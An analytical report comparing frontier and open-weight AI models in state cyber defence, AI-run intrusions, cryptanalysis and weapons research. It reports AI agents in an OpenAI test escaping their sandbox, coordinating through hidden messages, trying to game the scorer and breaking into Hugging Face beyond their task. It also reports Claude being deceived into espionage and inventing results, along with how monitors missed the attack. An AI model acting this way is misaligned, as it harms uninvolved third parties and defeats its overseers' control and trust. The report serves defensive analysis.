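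States may have caught up sooner. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report from the American think tank CSIS, says most assessments suggest that China already has comparable models or will have them in slightly less than a year. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a joint warning in June from the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Uren takes it to mean that the agencies no longer think it possible to keep powerful hacking abilities away from malicious users.

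Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights a little under five months after Glasswing began. If a company found a flaw on the first day and took the typical 110 days to repair it, its customers had about a month to install the repair before anyone could download the new model. If the company found the flaw in June, GLM-5.3 came out before the repair was ready. The monthly estimates suggest that many flaws were found late. Mosk estimates increases over February of 27% and 68% in the first two months of access, and of 62% to 189% in later months.

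Companies can work faster than this when they have to. Once someone detects an attack on a previously unknown flaw, the median time to repair it is nine days, according to research that Mosk cites. But engineers can't put aside their other work for each of thousands of flaws, so a defender also has to judge which ones an attacker is likely to find and use.

Anthropic now assumes that a flaw one model finds will not stay secret for long. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that different searchers increasingly find the same flaws. From January 2027, Anthropic will give vendors and maintainers 30 days instead of 90 to repair a serious flaw, and 45 days to repair other flaws, before it publishes the details. This puts pressure on slow vendors, but many may miss the deadlines. Before Glasswing, the participating firms repaired only 28% of the flaws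 in Mosk's Zero Day Initiative data within 90 days.

Attackers have not obviously taken advantage of the backlog so far. VulnCheck knows of attacks on only two of the 442 flaws it traced to Anthropic. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, cited by Blanco, observed that nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after its weights came out. That is only weak reassurance, because investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used, and an intelligence service would try to keep its attacks hidden.

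### Military and infrastructure networks

Armed forces use many of the same operating systems, browsers and network devices as companies. Any defence ministry that runs Windows, friendly or hostile, gets Microsoft's security fixes whether or not it has access to Mythos Preview. For these shared products, the manufacturer needs the best model. A country without access to frontier models is at a disadvantage mainly in products that its own companies make, and Mosk's estimates suggest that this disadvantage can emerge within six months.

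The study can't show how much a frontier model would help protect software that only armed forces use, such as the code in weapons and command systems. None of the Glasswing firms is mainly an arms manufacturer, and flaws in secret software do not appear in public catalogues. The owner of such software would have to search it with a model trusted with classified code. An open-weight model running on the owner's machines could meet that condition, even if it found fewer flaws.

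There is little direct evidence on defence systems. CSIS mentions a report that Mythos was able to breach the US government's most sensitive classified systems within hours, but gives no details of the test. If the report is right, these systems had serious weaknesses that a frontier model could help find, but the report does not show how quickly the government could repair them. CSIS also says the strongest results from AI in cyber defence still come from controlled or pilot settings.

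Defenders with access to a model may still be unable to use it in time. Ondrejka (2026), in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*, points out that American defenders have to go through authorisation, procurement, compliance and audit, while attackers use whatever works. Ondrejka's company sells planning software to military commands, so it has an interest in easier access, but slow approval would still use up much of a short lead.

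Repairs are slowest in old and embedded systems, such as the controllers in power stations, ships and water plants. Operators may have to shut down equipment to update it, and the manufacturer may no longer exist. Anthropic makes an exception for critical infrastructure in its new deadlines because owners can't always repair it within 30 or 45 days. A specialist quoted in SecureWorld's *Alert* expects cheap open-weight models to do the most damage to such systems, because owners often don't know which devices they have and rarely update them.

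Mosk's data on Chinese products roughly indicate how attackers treat embedded devices, because the flaws they used were mostly in routers and cameras. Only a quarter of these flaws were already in use when they became public, compared with more than half at the Glasswing firms. The first evidence of an attack came a median of 175 days after publication, though part of that delay may be slow detection. If owners leave a device unrepaired for six months, an attacker can use an older model to exploit a flaw that is already public, and doesn't need a frontier model to find a new one.

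## AI-run intrusions in the field and the use of AI against them

Since late 2025, several governments and companies have found intrusions in which AI agents carried out much of the attack. Unlike the tests on cyber ranges, these intrusions hit networks that were in use and, in some cases, monitored. The best documented is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, where the attacking agents ran on OpenAI's models and the company investigated with an open-weight model.

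### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that a group it calls GTG-1002 was using Claude Code to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the group as sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had about 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group got into a handful of them.

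The operators chose a target, and software they had built around Claude split the attack into small jobs that looked harmless on their own, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing defences. Claude then searched for weaknesses, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords on other machines and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value.

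Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, it spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. A small team could therefore work on many targets at once. The percentage measures only effort, though, and people still decided when to attack, when to use stolen passwords and what data to take.

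Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them, reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its claims, which used up some of the time they had saved. Anthropic does not explain why most of the attacks failed, so it is unclear whether a better model would have got into many more of the 30 organisations.

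Anthropic banned accounts as it found them over the next ten days and warned affected organisations. It could do this only because the group was using a closed model. Most of the group's tools were ordinary open-source programs for testing security, and by the summer of 2026 an open-weight model could probably have run the same campaign. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 got as far on AISI's cyber range The Last Ones as Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released after it had stopped GTG-1002.

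### The campaign against Taiwan

On 12 August 2026, the Israeli security company Dream reported that AI agents working almost on their own had broken into an Asian government's systems. Dream did not name the country, but the Financial Times identified it as Taiwan, according to the newsletter Exploring ChatGPT. CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* reports that Dream had found nearly 1,400 of the attackers' files in an online archive.

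The agents attacked in 12 waves from 1 to 4 July, with up to eight working in parallel, according to Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster*. They started from one government website and used the login information it published to find 21 connected systems. They took over more than 85 accounts by trying passwords based on employees' identifiers, and copied more than 2,500 personnel records.

The agents then targeted a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. Lagonsin (2026), in *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach*, reports that the operation moved into these organisations. But in the passage CyberScoop quotes, Dream says only that the agents scanned them for weaknesses, which is much easier than breaking into them.

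Nobody has publicly established which model the attackers used. Exploring ChatGPT notes that Dream recovered only the structure around the model. CyberScoop refers to open-source models, but the two products it names, Hermes and OpenClaw, are agent harnesses, not models. The attackers had to tell the model that the work was an authorised security test, but this does not show that the model was closed, because open-weight models also refuse some requests. The campaign is therefore not good evidence that an open-weight model can break into a government's systems.

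Tenable attributes the break-ins to weak passwords, misconfigured systems and exposed administration pages, and found no single software flaw behind them. The agents also tried something harder. They found a guide to the national login system, downloaded sample code and searched it for flaws, but nothing they found led to a working exploit. A stronger model might have done more with the code, but the attackers got the personnel records without exploiting it.

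Taiwan's account makes the attack sound less autonomous. Officials described a mix of conventional hacking and AI agents, according to Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites*. The digital ministry told Reuters that the affected bodies had successfully "handled" the incident, Blanchard and Satter report. The attackers' identity is also uncertain. They wrote to each other in the simplified characters used in mainland China, and Tenable thinks a contractor close to the Chinese state or a patriotic volunteer is slightly more likely than the state itself. All of this rests on Dream's analysis of the files, which no second company has corroborated.

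In a smaller case, a Chinese-speaking individual known as knaithe connected one of DeepSeek's models to the Hermes agent, which scanned 460 targets, according to CybersecAsia's *Autonomous AI agent scans 460 targets, exposes hacking infrastructure after error* (2026). Knaithe stole data from three targets and ran commands on 11 other systems, but Tenable reports that knaithe did these break-ins by hand. The model therefore saved a skilled attacker only the work of searching.

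### OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of a test that OpenAI was running in July 2026. The test used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to exploit a given software flaw. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the most its models could do, and it kept the agents in closed environments that were supposed to have no internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the two models that took part in the attack were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model of similar size that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents.

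Some of the tasks seem to be impossible, and no model has solved 198 of them. Many agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave each other notes in a shared store of software packages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed in these messages were among the 198 unsolved tasks.

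The agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to, after inferring that the site might hold material related to their tasks. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions, while METR concludes that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. METR's investigators could read the agents' written reasoning, but there was so much of it that they relied heavily on other AI agents to review it, and those agents often made mistakes.

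On 8 July, agents reached the internet through a flaw in the package store. Two days later, one of them found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials (secret codes that give access to an account) in a public dataset and shared them with the others. On 11 July, an agent uploaded a dataset designed to make Hugging Face's servers reveal their files, which contained more credentials. Other agents used the same method and found a way to run commands on the servers.

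The agents had administrator access across several groups of servers less than 13 hours after first running code on one server. By 13 July they had run code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign that the agents tampered with the site's public models.

The unreleased model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol's agents had a smaller part. One of them repeated an exploit that another agent had worked out, took over a different server, and tried but failed to get wider access. The two models are similar in size, so the unreleased model's training in persistence and teamwork may explain the difference better than general ability does.

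METR found that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. A state could build some of this teamwork into a harness for an open-weight model, since in Anthropic's experiment on open-source software, agents that shared information also found far more flaws than agents working separately.

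The unreleased model's persistence also led the agents to attack a company that nobody had chosen as a target, which an intelligence service would not want. OpenAI found that using the harness and instructions from its commercial products could reduce agents' tendency to break into systems outside the task more than a hundredfold. It is unknown how much such instructions would weaken a deliberate attack.

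A hostile group would have had an easier start than OpenAI's agents because it would not have had to escape from a closed environment, but it would still have had to get into Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) argue in *Sovereign by necessity?* that AI-run campaigns have so far exploited familiar weaknesses, and that AI does not yet create access where basic security is sound. The Taiwanese case fits that description well. At Hugging Face, the agents used carelessly exposed credentials, but they also discovered for themselves the flaws in how the site processed datasets. An open-weight model might have struggled to find those flaws. Kimi K3, tested in the same month, could not complete any browser exploits, although browser flaws are a different and probably harder kind.

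### How Hugging Face used GLM-5.2

In its own account, Hugging Face describes using GLM-5.2 only to investigate the attack after it was detected, whereas Fortune (2026) reported that the company used the model to detect it. The first warning came from a system that uses a language model to pick out suspicious signals from the company's security records. Hugging Face does not name that model.

To find out what the intruders had done, Hugging Face's staff first sent the records to frontier models through their developers' APIs. The records were full of real attack commands and exploit code, and the developers' filters blocked them because the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then analyzed the records with GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the records from being sent outside the company.

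GLM-5.2's agents went through more than 17,000 recorded events. They reconstructed the order of the attack, listed the traces it left, worked out which credentials the intruders touched and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of days. It has not published an error rate or a comparison with another model, so a frontier model without filters might have been faster or more accurate. But GLM-5.2 was good enough to analyse an attack led by a model that OpenAI had never released, which suggests that this kind of investigation is a threshold task.

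The developers could remove the obstacle by exempting investigators they trust. An exemption would be less useful to a defence ministry that can't send its network records to a company. A government that relies on a foreign closed model can also lose access to it during a crisis. In June 2026, a US export order led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models everywhere, and Woodward and Rogoyski write that government users in allied countries lost access without warning. Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before an attack happens.

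### Why most known cases involve closed models or careless attackers

Developers can spot misuse of closed models, but not of open-weight models that attackers run themselves. Anthropic published a misuse report in September 2026, and Malpedia, a catalogue of malware and hacking groups at the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE, links 37 of Anthropic's labels for groups of users to that report. In its report on GTG-1002, Anthropic notes that it can see only the use of Claude.

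Uneven detection can greatly distort the public record. Suppose attackers run 100 campaigns with closed models and 100 with open-weight ones. If developers spot 60 of the closed-model campaigns, and accidents expose 5% of the remaining 140, the public will hear of 62 campaigns with closed models and five with open-weight ones. The small number of confirmed attacks with open-weight models is therefore weak evidence that attackers avoid them.

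Victims usually can't tell which model was used against them. When Hugging Face published its account on 16 July, it had analysed a detailed record of the attack but still did not know which model was behind it, or even whether the model was open or closed. OpenAI, which had run the agents, identified the model. If a foreign intelligence service had run them, Hugging Face might never have found out.

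Most of the other cases came to light because the attackers were careless. Knaithe exposed a whole workspace by misconfiguring Hermes. The hackers who attacked Thailand's finance ministry left a server open, and researchers found hundreds of files on it, including the AI agent's logs (The Record, *Hackers used autonomous AI agent to spy on Thailand's finance ministry*). Trend Micro used leaked conversations to study a group that, with an AI agent's help, broke into six Mexican government bodies in nine days around New Year 2026. A capable intelligence service is less likely to make such mistakes, so the known cases probably understate what the best attackers do with AI.

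### Detecting an AI-run intrusion

A defender's model can recognise an attack that it could not carry out itself. Current AI attackers make this easier by acting conspicuously, for example by testing long lists of passwords or scanning many connected systems within minutes. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a March 2026 finding by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that AI-run attacks tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. Taiwan's monitoring units also noticed unusual activity in July, before Dream published anything, according to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026).

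At Hugging Face, the weak point seems to have been how long a warning took to reach a person. The main attack took place over a weekend, and by Sunday the agents had administrator access. In a post the following Thursday, Hugging Face dated the detection only to "earlier this week". It has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach someone within minutes on any day of the week.

OpenAI had better models than Hugging Face but was slower to understand what was happening. On 27 June, a monitoring tool warned that something was scanning OpenAI's research network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and decided they did not have to stop it. On 5 July, they found that someone had taken over the package store, and they shut the store down, but they resumed the cyber tests two days later. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July, a week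 after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face made it public.

OpenAI already had an AI system that reviews agents' actions in its commercial products, but it was not using the system to watch these agents. When OpenAI later ran the system on some of the recorded attacks, it flagged many of the dangerous actions, so the model was good enough to detect the attack.

A better model might help attackers avoid detection by spreading its actions over weeks or imitating an employee's normal work, and the defender might then need a better model to notice. AISI's ranges don't reward stealth, so they can't show how close attackers are to doing this.

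### Responding in time

AI agents can recover from a setback faster than a person can react to it. Tenable describes an attack by the group JADEPUFFER in which an agent failed to add a new account to a system, worked out why and sent a corrected set of commands, all within 31 seconds. At that pace, an agent could make 58 corrections in the half hour a person might need to read an alert and decide what to do.

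Whole attacks have been much slower. The agents at Hugging Face took most of 13 hours to get from one server to administrator access, the campaign in Taiwan lasted four days, and GTG-1002's agents had to wait for human approval at each important step. A person who responded within an hour or two could have interrupted any of them. The time available to respond will probably shrink, since GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed less than half as long as its predecessor on AISI's Zero Energy range.

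The first steps in responding to an intrusion are to cancel a credential or disconnect a machine, which ordinary software can do in seconds if someone has authorised it in advance. Deciding when to authorise it is harder, because a false alarm could cut off a hospital or a military headquarters. A more accurate model would cause fewer false alarms, so a commander might trust it to act alone in more situations. A better model could help in this way even if the attacker's model is mediocre.

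Model quality also affects whether a defender can find every route an attacker could use to get back in. On 19 July, agents running on another unreleased OpenAI model found decryption material and code that the earlier agents had left in the package store, and used them to create new administrator credentials. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. Removing the accounts would not have been enough, since agents with the decryption material and code could have made new ones. A fast response may achieve little if the attacker's model is much better at hiding such routes than the defender's model is at finding them.

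The experiments by Alias Robotics show that automatic defence can work against AI attackers. Testing whether the defender needs a model as good as the attacker's would require comparing a frontier model with an older one as the defender, on the same network and against the same attacker. The incidents don't provide this comparison, because no one repeated the same attack against different defenders.

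### Deceiving or corrupting the attacker's model

Deception seems to be the part of defence that depends least on having a model as good as the attacker's. GTG-1002's operators got Claude to attack real organisations by lying to it about who they were, which took no AI. Defenders are in a worse position than operators because they don't write the model's instructions, but they control much of what an intruding agent reads, such as files, login pages and technical documents.

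The known attacks suggest that agents would often take such bait. Claude told GTG-1002's operators that public information was an important discovery, so it might also have mistaken a planted document for a real one. In Taiwan, the agents followed a link in a website's code to a technical guide and spent time on sample programs that didn't help them. A defender could put a false guide in the same place, with passwords that raise an alarm when someone tries them.

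Frontier agents also make mistakes like this. OpenAI's agents soon worked out how to produce correct answers to their tasks without solving them, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the answers. METR believes OpenAI had never built that check. The agents' large joint projects, including the attack on Hugging Face, grew out of this mistaken belief, which nobody had tried to plant. A defender might not be able to plant a false belief as easily as the agents formed this one, because agents may be more suspicious of a file on an enemy's server than of their own conclusions.

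Sharing information makes a group of agents stronger but also gives a defender more ways to monitor and disrupt them. OpenAI's agents put commands in a public dataset on Hugging Face itself, and the servers they had taken over checked it for new ones every five seconds. Hugging Face could have read the commands or deleted the dataset once it knew where to look. A false message on the agents' shared board might have misled hundreds of them at once.

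Another possibility is to corrupt the sources a model uses. The agents in Taiwan looked up attack techniques in public databases and code repositories during the operation. Woodward and Rogoyski describe attackers who poison such repositories so that AI agents copy malicious code into their own work without detecting it. A state could do the same to an enemy's agents, but it would risk harming everyone else who uses the repository.

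Defenders' models can be misled in the same way, because investigating an intrusion means reading text that the intruder wrote, possibly to deceive the model. Hugging Face says that GLM-5.2 could tell decoys from real damage, but an attacker who had known that Hugging Face would use GLM-5.2 could have tested decoys on a private copy first.

Whether an enemy's model is open or closed may therefore matter more for deception than how capable it is. If an enemy's agents run on an open-weight model, the defender can download the same model and test traps on it until one works reliably. If the agents run on an unreleased model, the defender has to guess how they will react and may get only one chance.

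## Codebreaking results from unreleased and public models

An intelligence service that finds a weakness in a widely used cipher can read many targets' messages, including ones it recorded years ago, without breaking into their networks. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a December warning from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US codebreaking service, that adversaries are "already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once the capabilities become available".

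A newly discovered weakness in a cipher is most valuable while it is secret. Targets who learn of it will change ciphers, and a rival who also discovers it can protect its own messages. The first state to find a weakness can also move its own secrets to a safer cipher before anyone else can read them. A lead of a few months in AI could therefore be valuable if the best models are the only ones that can find such weaknesses.

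### Public keys and hard problems

Two people who already share a secret key can encrypt messages with a symmetric cipher such as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), but people who don't share one need public-key encryption. The recipient publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps secret a second key that decrypts it. Similar mathematics produces digital signatures, which prove who wrote a message or a software update.

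In RSA, the best-known public-key system, the public key contains the product of two large prime numbers. Multiplying the primes is easy, but recovering them from the product (factoring) takes an enormous amount of computing if the number is long enough. A large quantum computer could factor such numbers quickly, though nobody has built one yet. NIST, the US standards agency, has therefore adopted post-quantum standards meant to resist such machines, including ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures.

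Both standards rely on lattices, grids of points in very many dimensions. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026) explains that a grid is easy to navigate with the secret key and very hard without it. The lattices in ML-KEM and ML-DSA are structured, meaning they follow an algebraic pattern. This pattern makes the systems more efficient but gives attackers something extra to exploit.

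People trust these cryptographic systems because experts have tried to break them and failed. AI models that can do original mathematics could find attacks those experts missed, so the failures are now weaker evidence that the systems are secure.

### What Mythos Preview found

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two attacks that Mythos Preview found when only selected organisations could use the model. One was on HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme that NIST was considering as an additional standard and that had survived two years of expert review. Mythos Preview found and verified the attack, which halves the effective length of HAWK's keys, in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000.

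The expected number of operations needed to attack HAWK's smallest keys fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remained impractical to attack. *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (Wetmore, 2026) reports that HAWK's designers withdrew it from NIST's competition. The researcher who worked with the model had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on managing the project.

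The other attack was on a weakened version of AES that scrambles the message seven times instead of ten. Cryptographers study such versions to judge the full cipher's safety margin. Mythos Preview made the best previous attack 200 to 800 times faster, but an attacker would still need the encrypted versions of 2^105 messages of their own choosing. Nobody could collect that many, and the full cipher is unaffected.

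The model found the AES attack in about a week, but two researchers who were not cryptographers needed nearly a month to check it. A government with its own cryptographers could check such results faster, so it would get more use out of the same model.

Practical attacks are much easier to check. Mythos Preview also found a way to recover keys from LEA, a cipher for small devices, when it was reduced to 13 of its 24 rounds of scrambling. Anthropic's researchers could test this attack by choosing a random key and checking whether the attack recovered it. An intelligence service could test thousands of a model's ideas this way, so codebreaking suits a weaker model with plenty of computing power, if the model can come up with the necessary idea at all.

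### The lattice papers

On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on results that an internal research version of Claude had found. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that one paper describes a new way for a quantum computer to attack the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, while the other three support the security of lattice-based encryption. The proofs are machine-checked.

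The new attack runs in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size n (polynomial time) but more slowly than 2^n (exponential time). An example is n^(log n), whose exponent rises slowly with n. As n goes from 256 to 1,024, n^(log n) grows from 2^64 to 2^100, using base-2 logarithms, while 2^n grows from 2^256 to 2^1024. Making such lattices larger therefore adds much less security against quantum computers than cryptographers had believed.

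The attack does not break the ML-KEM and ML-DSA standards. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 experts, studied the results before publication. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time as n^(poly(k) log n), where k is the number of structured components in the lattice and poly(k) is a polynomial in k. The attack gains most as n grows, but ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and raise k to reach higher security levels. Even against the smallest versions, the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations.

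CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon, but does not know whether they can make it efficient enough to threaten real keys. It advises organisations to continue moving to the new standards at the highest security level they can support. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that NIST said on 3 December it had assessed Anthropic's research and was still confident in the standards. Anthropic says the results lower its long-term confidence in structured lattices.

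An unreleased model found an attack that specialists had missed, but no intelligence service can use it to read messages. The negative results are more useful to governments for now. Anthropic found no better way to attack any mainstream lattice system with ordinary computers, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. Anthropic showed the results to the US government before publication, but any government has been able to read them since 30 November, with or without access to the model.

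### The unpublished discoveries

The results most relevant to espionage are still secret. On 2 December, the NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies said the discoveries did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA separately told the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum encryption.

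In its guidance, the NSA told them to find and remove several encryption methods that it had not approved for those networks. It did not say that anyone had broken or weakened these methods. It suggested that longer keys, such as 3,072-bit RSA keys, might serve as a stopgap for systems that can't yet change.

The next day, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that the discovery was new, valid and unrelated to the lattice papers. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it and said it would remain "the domain of national security", according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*.

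On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI reporting that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics rather than in faulty programs, and they don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies are not publishing their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.

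These accounts are not independent. The NCSC learned of the discovery from its American partner, and *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the government and the companies coordinated to calm fears. Outsiders can't tell how much computing an attack would take, or whether even a state could afford it. But both companies are acting as if the danger is real. They had planned to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum encryption several years from now, and they now aim to finish in the first half of 2027.

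This is the best evidence so far that a frontier model can give a codebreaking agency something an older one could not. The two companies do not say whether they found the same weakness. If they did, that would suggest the lead is easily lost, because two separate discoveries within months would mean that the ability comes with a general level of skill, which other developers' models will probably reach too.

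A government may also have found the weaknesses first. Soghoian asks whether the NSA, which claims to employ more mathematicians than any other American organisation, already knew of them. Only people with access to classified information can say. If the NSA did know, the AI companies' models gave it no new access and ended its monopoly on that knowledge.

### Factoring with coding agents

Older RSA keys became weaker in 2026 largely because of better engineering. The record for the largest RSA challenge number publicly factored had stood at 829 bits since 2020. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that Eric Lu of the software company Cognition used the company's Devin agent to factor an 862-bit number on 3 September, and that Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to factor an 896-bit number on 19 September. The agents adapted existing open-source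 software to graphics processors and ran it on idle machines.

Weis said that many organisations with data centres full of such processors could now break 1,024-bit keys. By the usual rough estimate for the best known method, factoring a 1,024-bit number takes about 30 times as much computing as factoring an 896-bit one. A large cluster could plausibly provide that. But 2,048-bit keys are common today, and breaking one takes about a billion times as much computing as breaking a 1,024-bit key. Better programming can't make up a difference that large, so an attacker would need a new mathematical idea or a quantum computer.

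Open-weight models are already strong at adapting existing software. On one test of programming jobs, the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than GPT-6 Astra. A state with Kimi K3.1 Pro, good engineers and a large cluster could probably match the September records. Skilled programmers could do the same work without AI, though more slowly.

In November, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in 1,024-bit RSA within weeks. One bypasses older protections on digital signatures, and the other concerns factoring such keys in bulk, according to Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (2026). Because experts steered the agents, the result shows less clearly than the HAWK attack what the model could do alone. Keys of this length are obsolete, but a more efficient way to factor many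 of them could help an agency with a large archive of old messages.

### Looking for an open-weight equivalent

No open-weight model is publicly known to have found a new mathematical weakness in a cipher comparable to those in HAWK or the lattice problems. This is only moderate evidence that they can't, because a state that succeeded would keep it secret and few outsiders would spend $100,000 on an attempt.

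GLM-5.3 built nearly as many exploits as Mythos Preview in one set of tests, but writing exploits is a different skill from finding mathematical weaknesses in cryptography. If GLM-5.3 were also nearly as good at the mathematics, a state could already use it to look for weaknesses like the one in HAWK. One way to test whether openly available models can do this would be to give HAWK's specification and the same budget to an open-weight model that finished training before Anthropic published the attack, such as GLM-5.2. CryptanalysisBench, a collection of ciphers that Anthropic assembled with academics in Zurich, Tel Aviv and Berlin, would allow a broader comparison.

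In the closest public case of outsiders catching up with a secret result, two students using AI agents reportedly took a weekend to reproduce about 80% of an improvement Google had withheld to circuits that a future quantum computer could use against Bitcoin's signatures. The source is weak. The cryptocurrency news site Coinlive relays the claim from Sreeram Kannan, the founder of EigenCloud, who was promoting a public contest on the same problem. It is unclear which model the agents used, and improving a known circuit is closer to engineering than to finding a new weakness.

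If Kannan is right, withholding a result's details may not protect it for long once others know it exists. American officials have now told every foreign codebreaker that there is something new to find, and that knowledge alone could help them. When Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to improve on known attacks on AES, the model at first would not try because it thought the task was impossible. It made progress only after a researcher pushed it to look for new ideas.

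### How long a secret discovery stays valuable

The NSA is trying to keep such discoveries from spreading. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story based on two unnamed sources, reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused AI-powered cryptography research at the agency's request. The NSA is also considering security clearances for people who do such work, limits on what commercial users can do, and a right to see significant findings first. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) cites an Axios report that the companies had told the agency they could plausibly break encryption.

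Soghoian told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research that American ones could not. One of the Reuters sources said the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. Comparing these figures slightly overstates the risk, because American models keep improving in the meantime and the NSA might be able to continue the research itself. But if American companies stop looking, they may miss further weaknesses in systems their own government uses.

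Anthropic's research has been on hold since October, so its discovery probably dates from then or earlier. If an open-weight model reaches the same level four to seven months after October, it could first find the weaknesses between February and May 2027, about when Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish protecting their own systems. It could take longer, because the unreleased model may have been well ahead of anything on sale.

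Governments are moving more slowly. Matishak and Martin report that a June executive order gives US agencies until 2030 to protect the keys of their most important systems, until 2031 for signatures and until 2035 for everything else. Britain wants its highest-priority systems to change by the end of 2030. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) warns that cryptography is developing faster than people are used to. CIRG recommends systems in which operators can quickly replace one cipher, which would also shorten the time that any secret discovery stays useful.

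Martin reports that about 70% of the browser traffic reaching the network company Cloudflare already uses ML-KEM, usually paired with an older method. An attacker would generally have to break both to read that traffic. A secret weakness in the older method alone would reveal little of it, but could still expose the rest, including messages from systems that are hard to update.

Changing ciphers does not protect messages that someone has already recorded. Suppose a ministry switches at the end of 2030, and its messages have to stay secret for ten years. An enemy that recorded messages just before the switch has until the end of 2040 to find a weakness in the old cipher. A weakness in a signature scheme, however, is useful to a forger only until people stop accepting signatures made with that scheme.

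Codebreaking is close to a threshold task for recorded messages. A state whose model finds a weakness a year after its rival's can still read the same archive, although some of the secrets will be out of date. Being first matters more for current messages, because the first state to find the weakness can read other countries' traffic while protecting its own. A country without a frontier model can limit that advantage by adopting the post-quantum standards, which are public and don't require AI to install.

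## Weapons research: how far a better model shortens the work

Even a model that is very good at theory and design may shorten a weapons programme only slightly, because a new weapon also has to work in tests, be manufactured and satisfy the officials responsible for its safety. By contrast, a codebreaking agency can use a new mathematical attack as soon as someone has checked it and found enough computing power to run it.

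### From theory to approval

Weapons programmes differ from country to country and their stages overlap, but most include the following kinds of work:

| Stage | Where AI can help | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Reading earlier research, doing calculations, suggesting ideas | Comparing ideas with measurements |
| Simulation | Writing code, setting up runs, comparing results | Supercomputer time, real data to check the simulation against |
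| Design | Generating and comparing many options | Agreeing on what the weapon has to do |
| Materials | Predicting properties, choosing which samples to make | Making samples and watching them age |
| Prototypes | Preparing designs for the machines that make parts | Obtaining, making and assembling parts |
| Testing | Planning tests, analysing the data | Access to test sites, repeat tests |
| Production | Scheduling, spotting faults | Factories, trained workers, scarce materials |
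| Approval | Drafting and checking documents | Safety reviews, legal and political decisions |

Language models and research agents help most with theory, simulation and design, which researchers do on computers. Software is unusual because engineers can also build it and do most of the testing on computers. A new program for an existing drone could therefore reach troops much sooner than a new aircraft.

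### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

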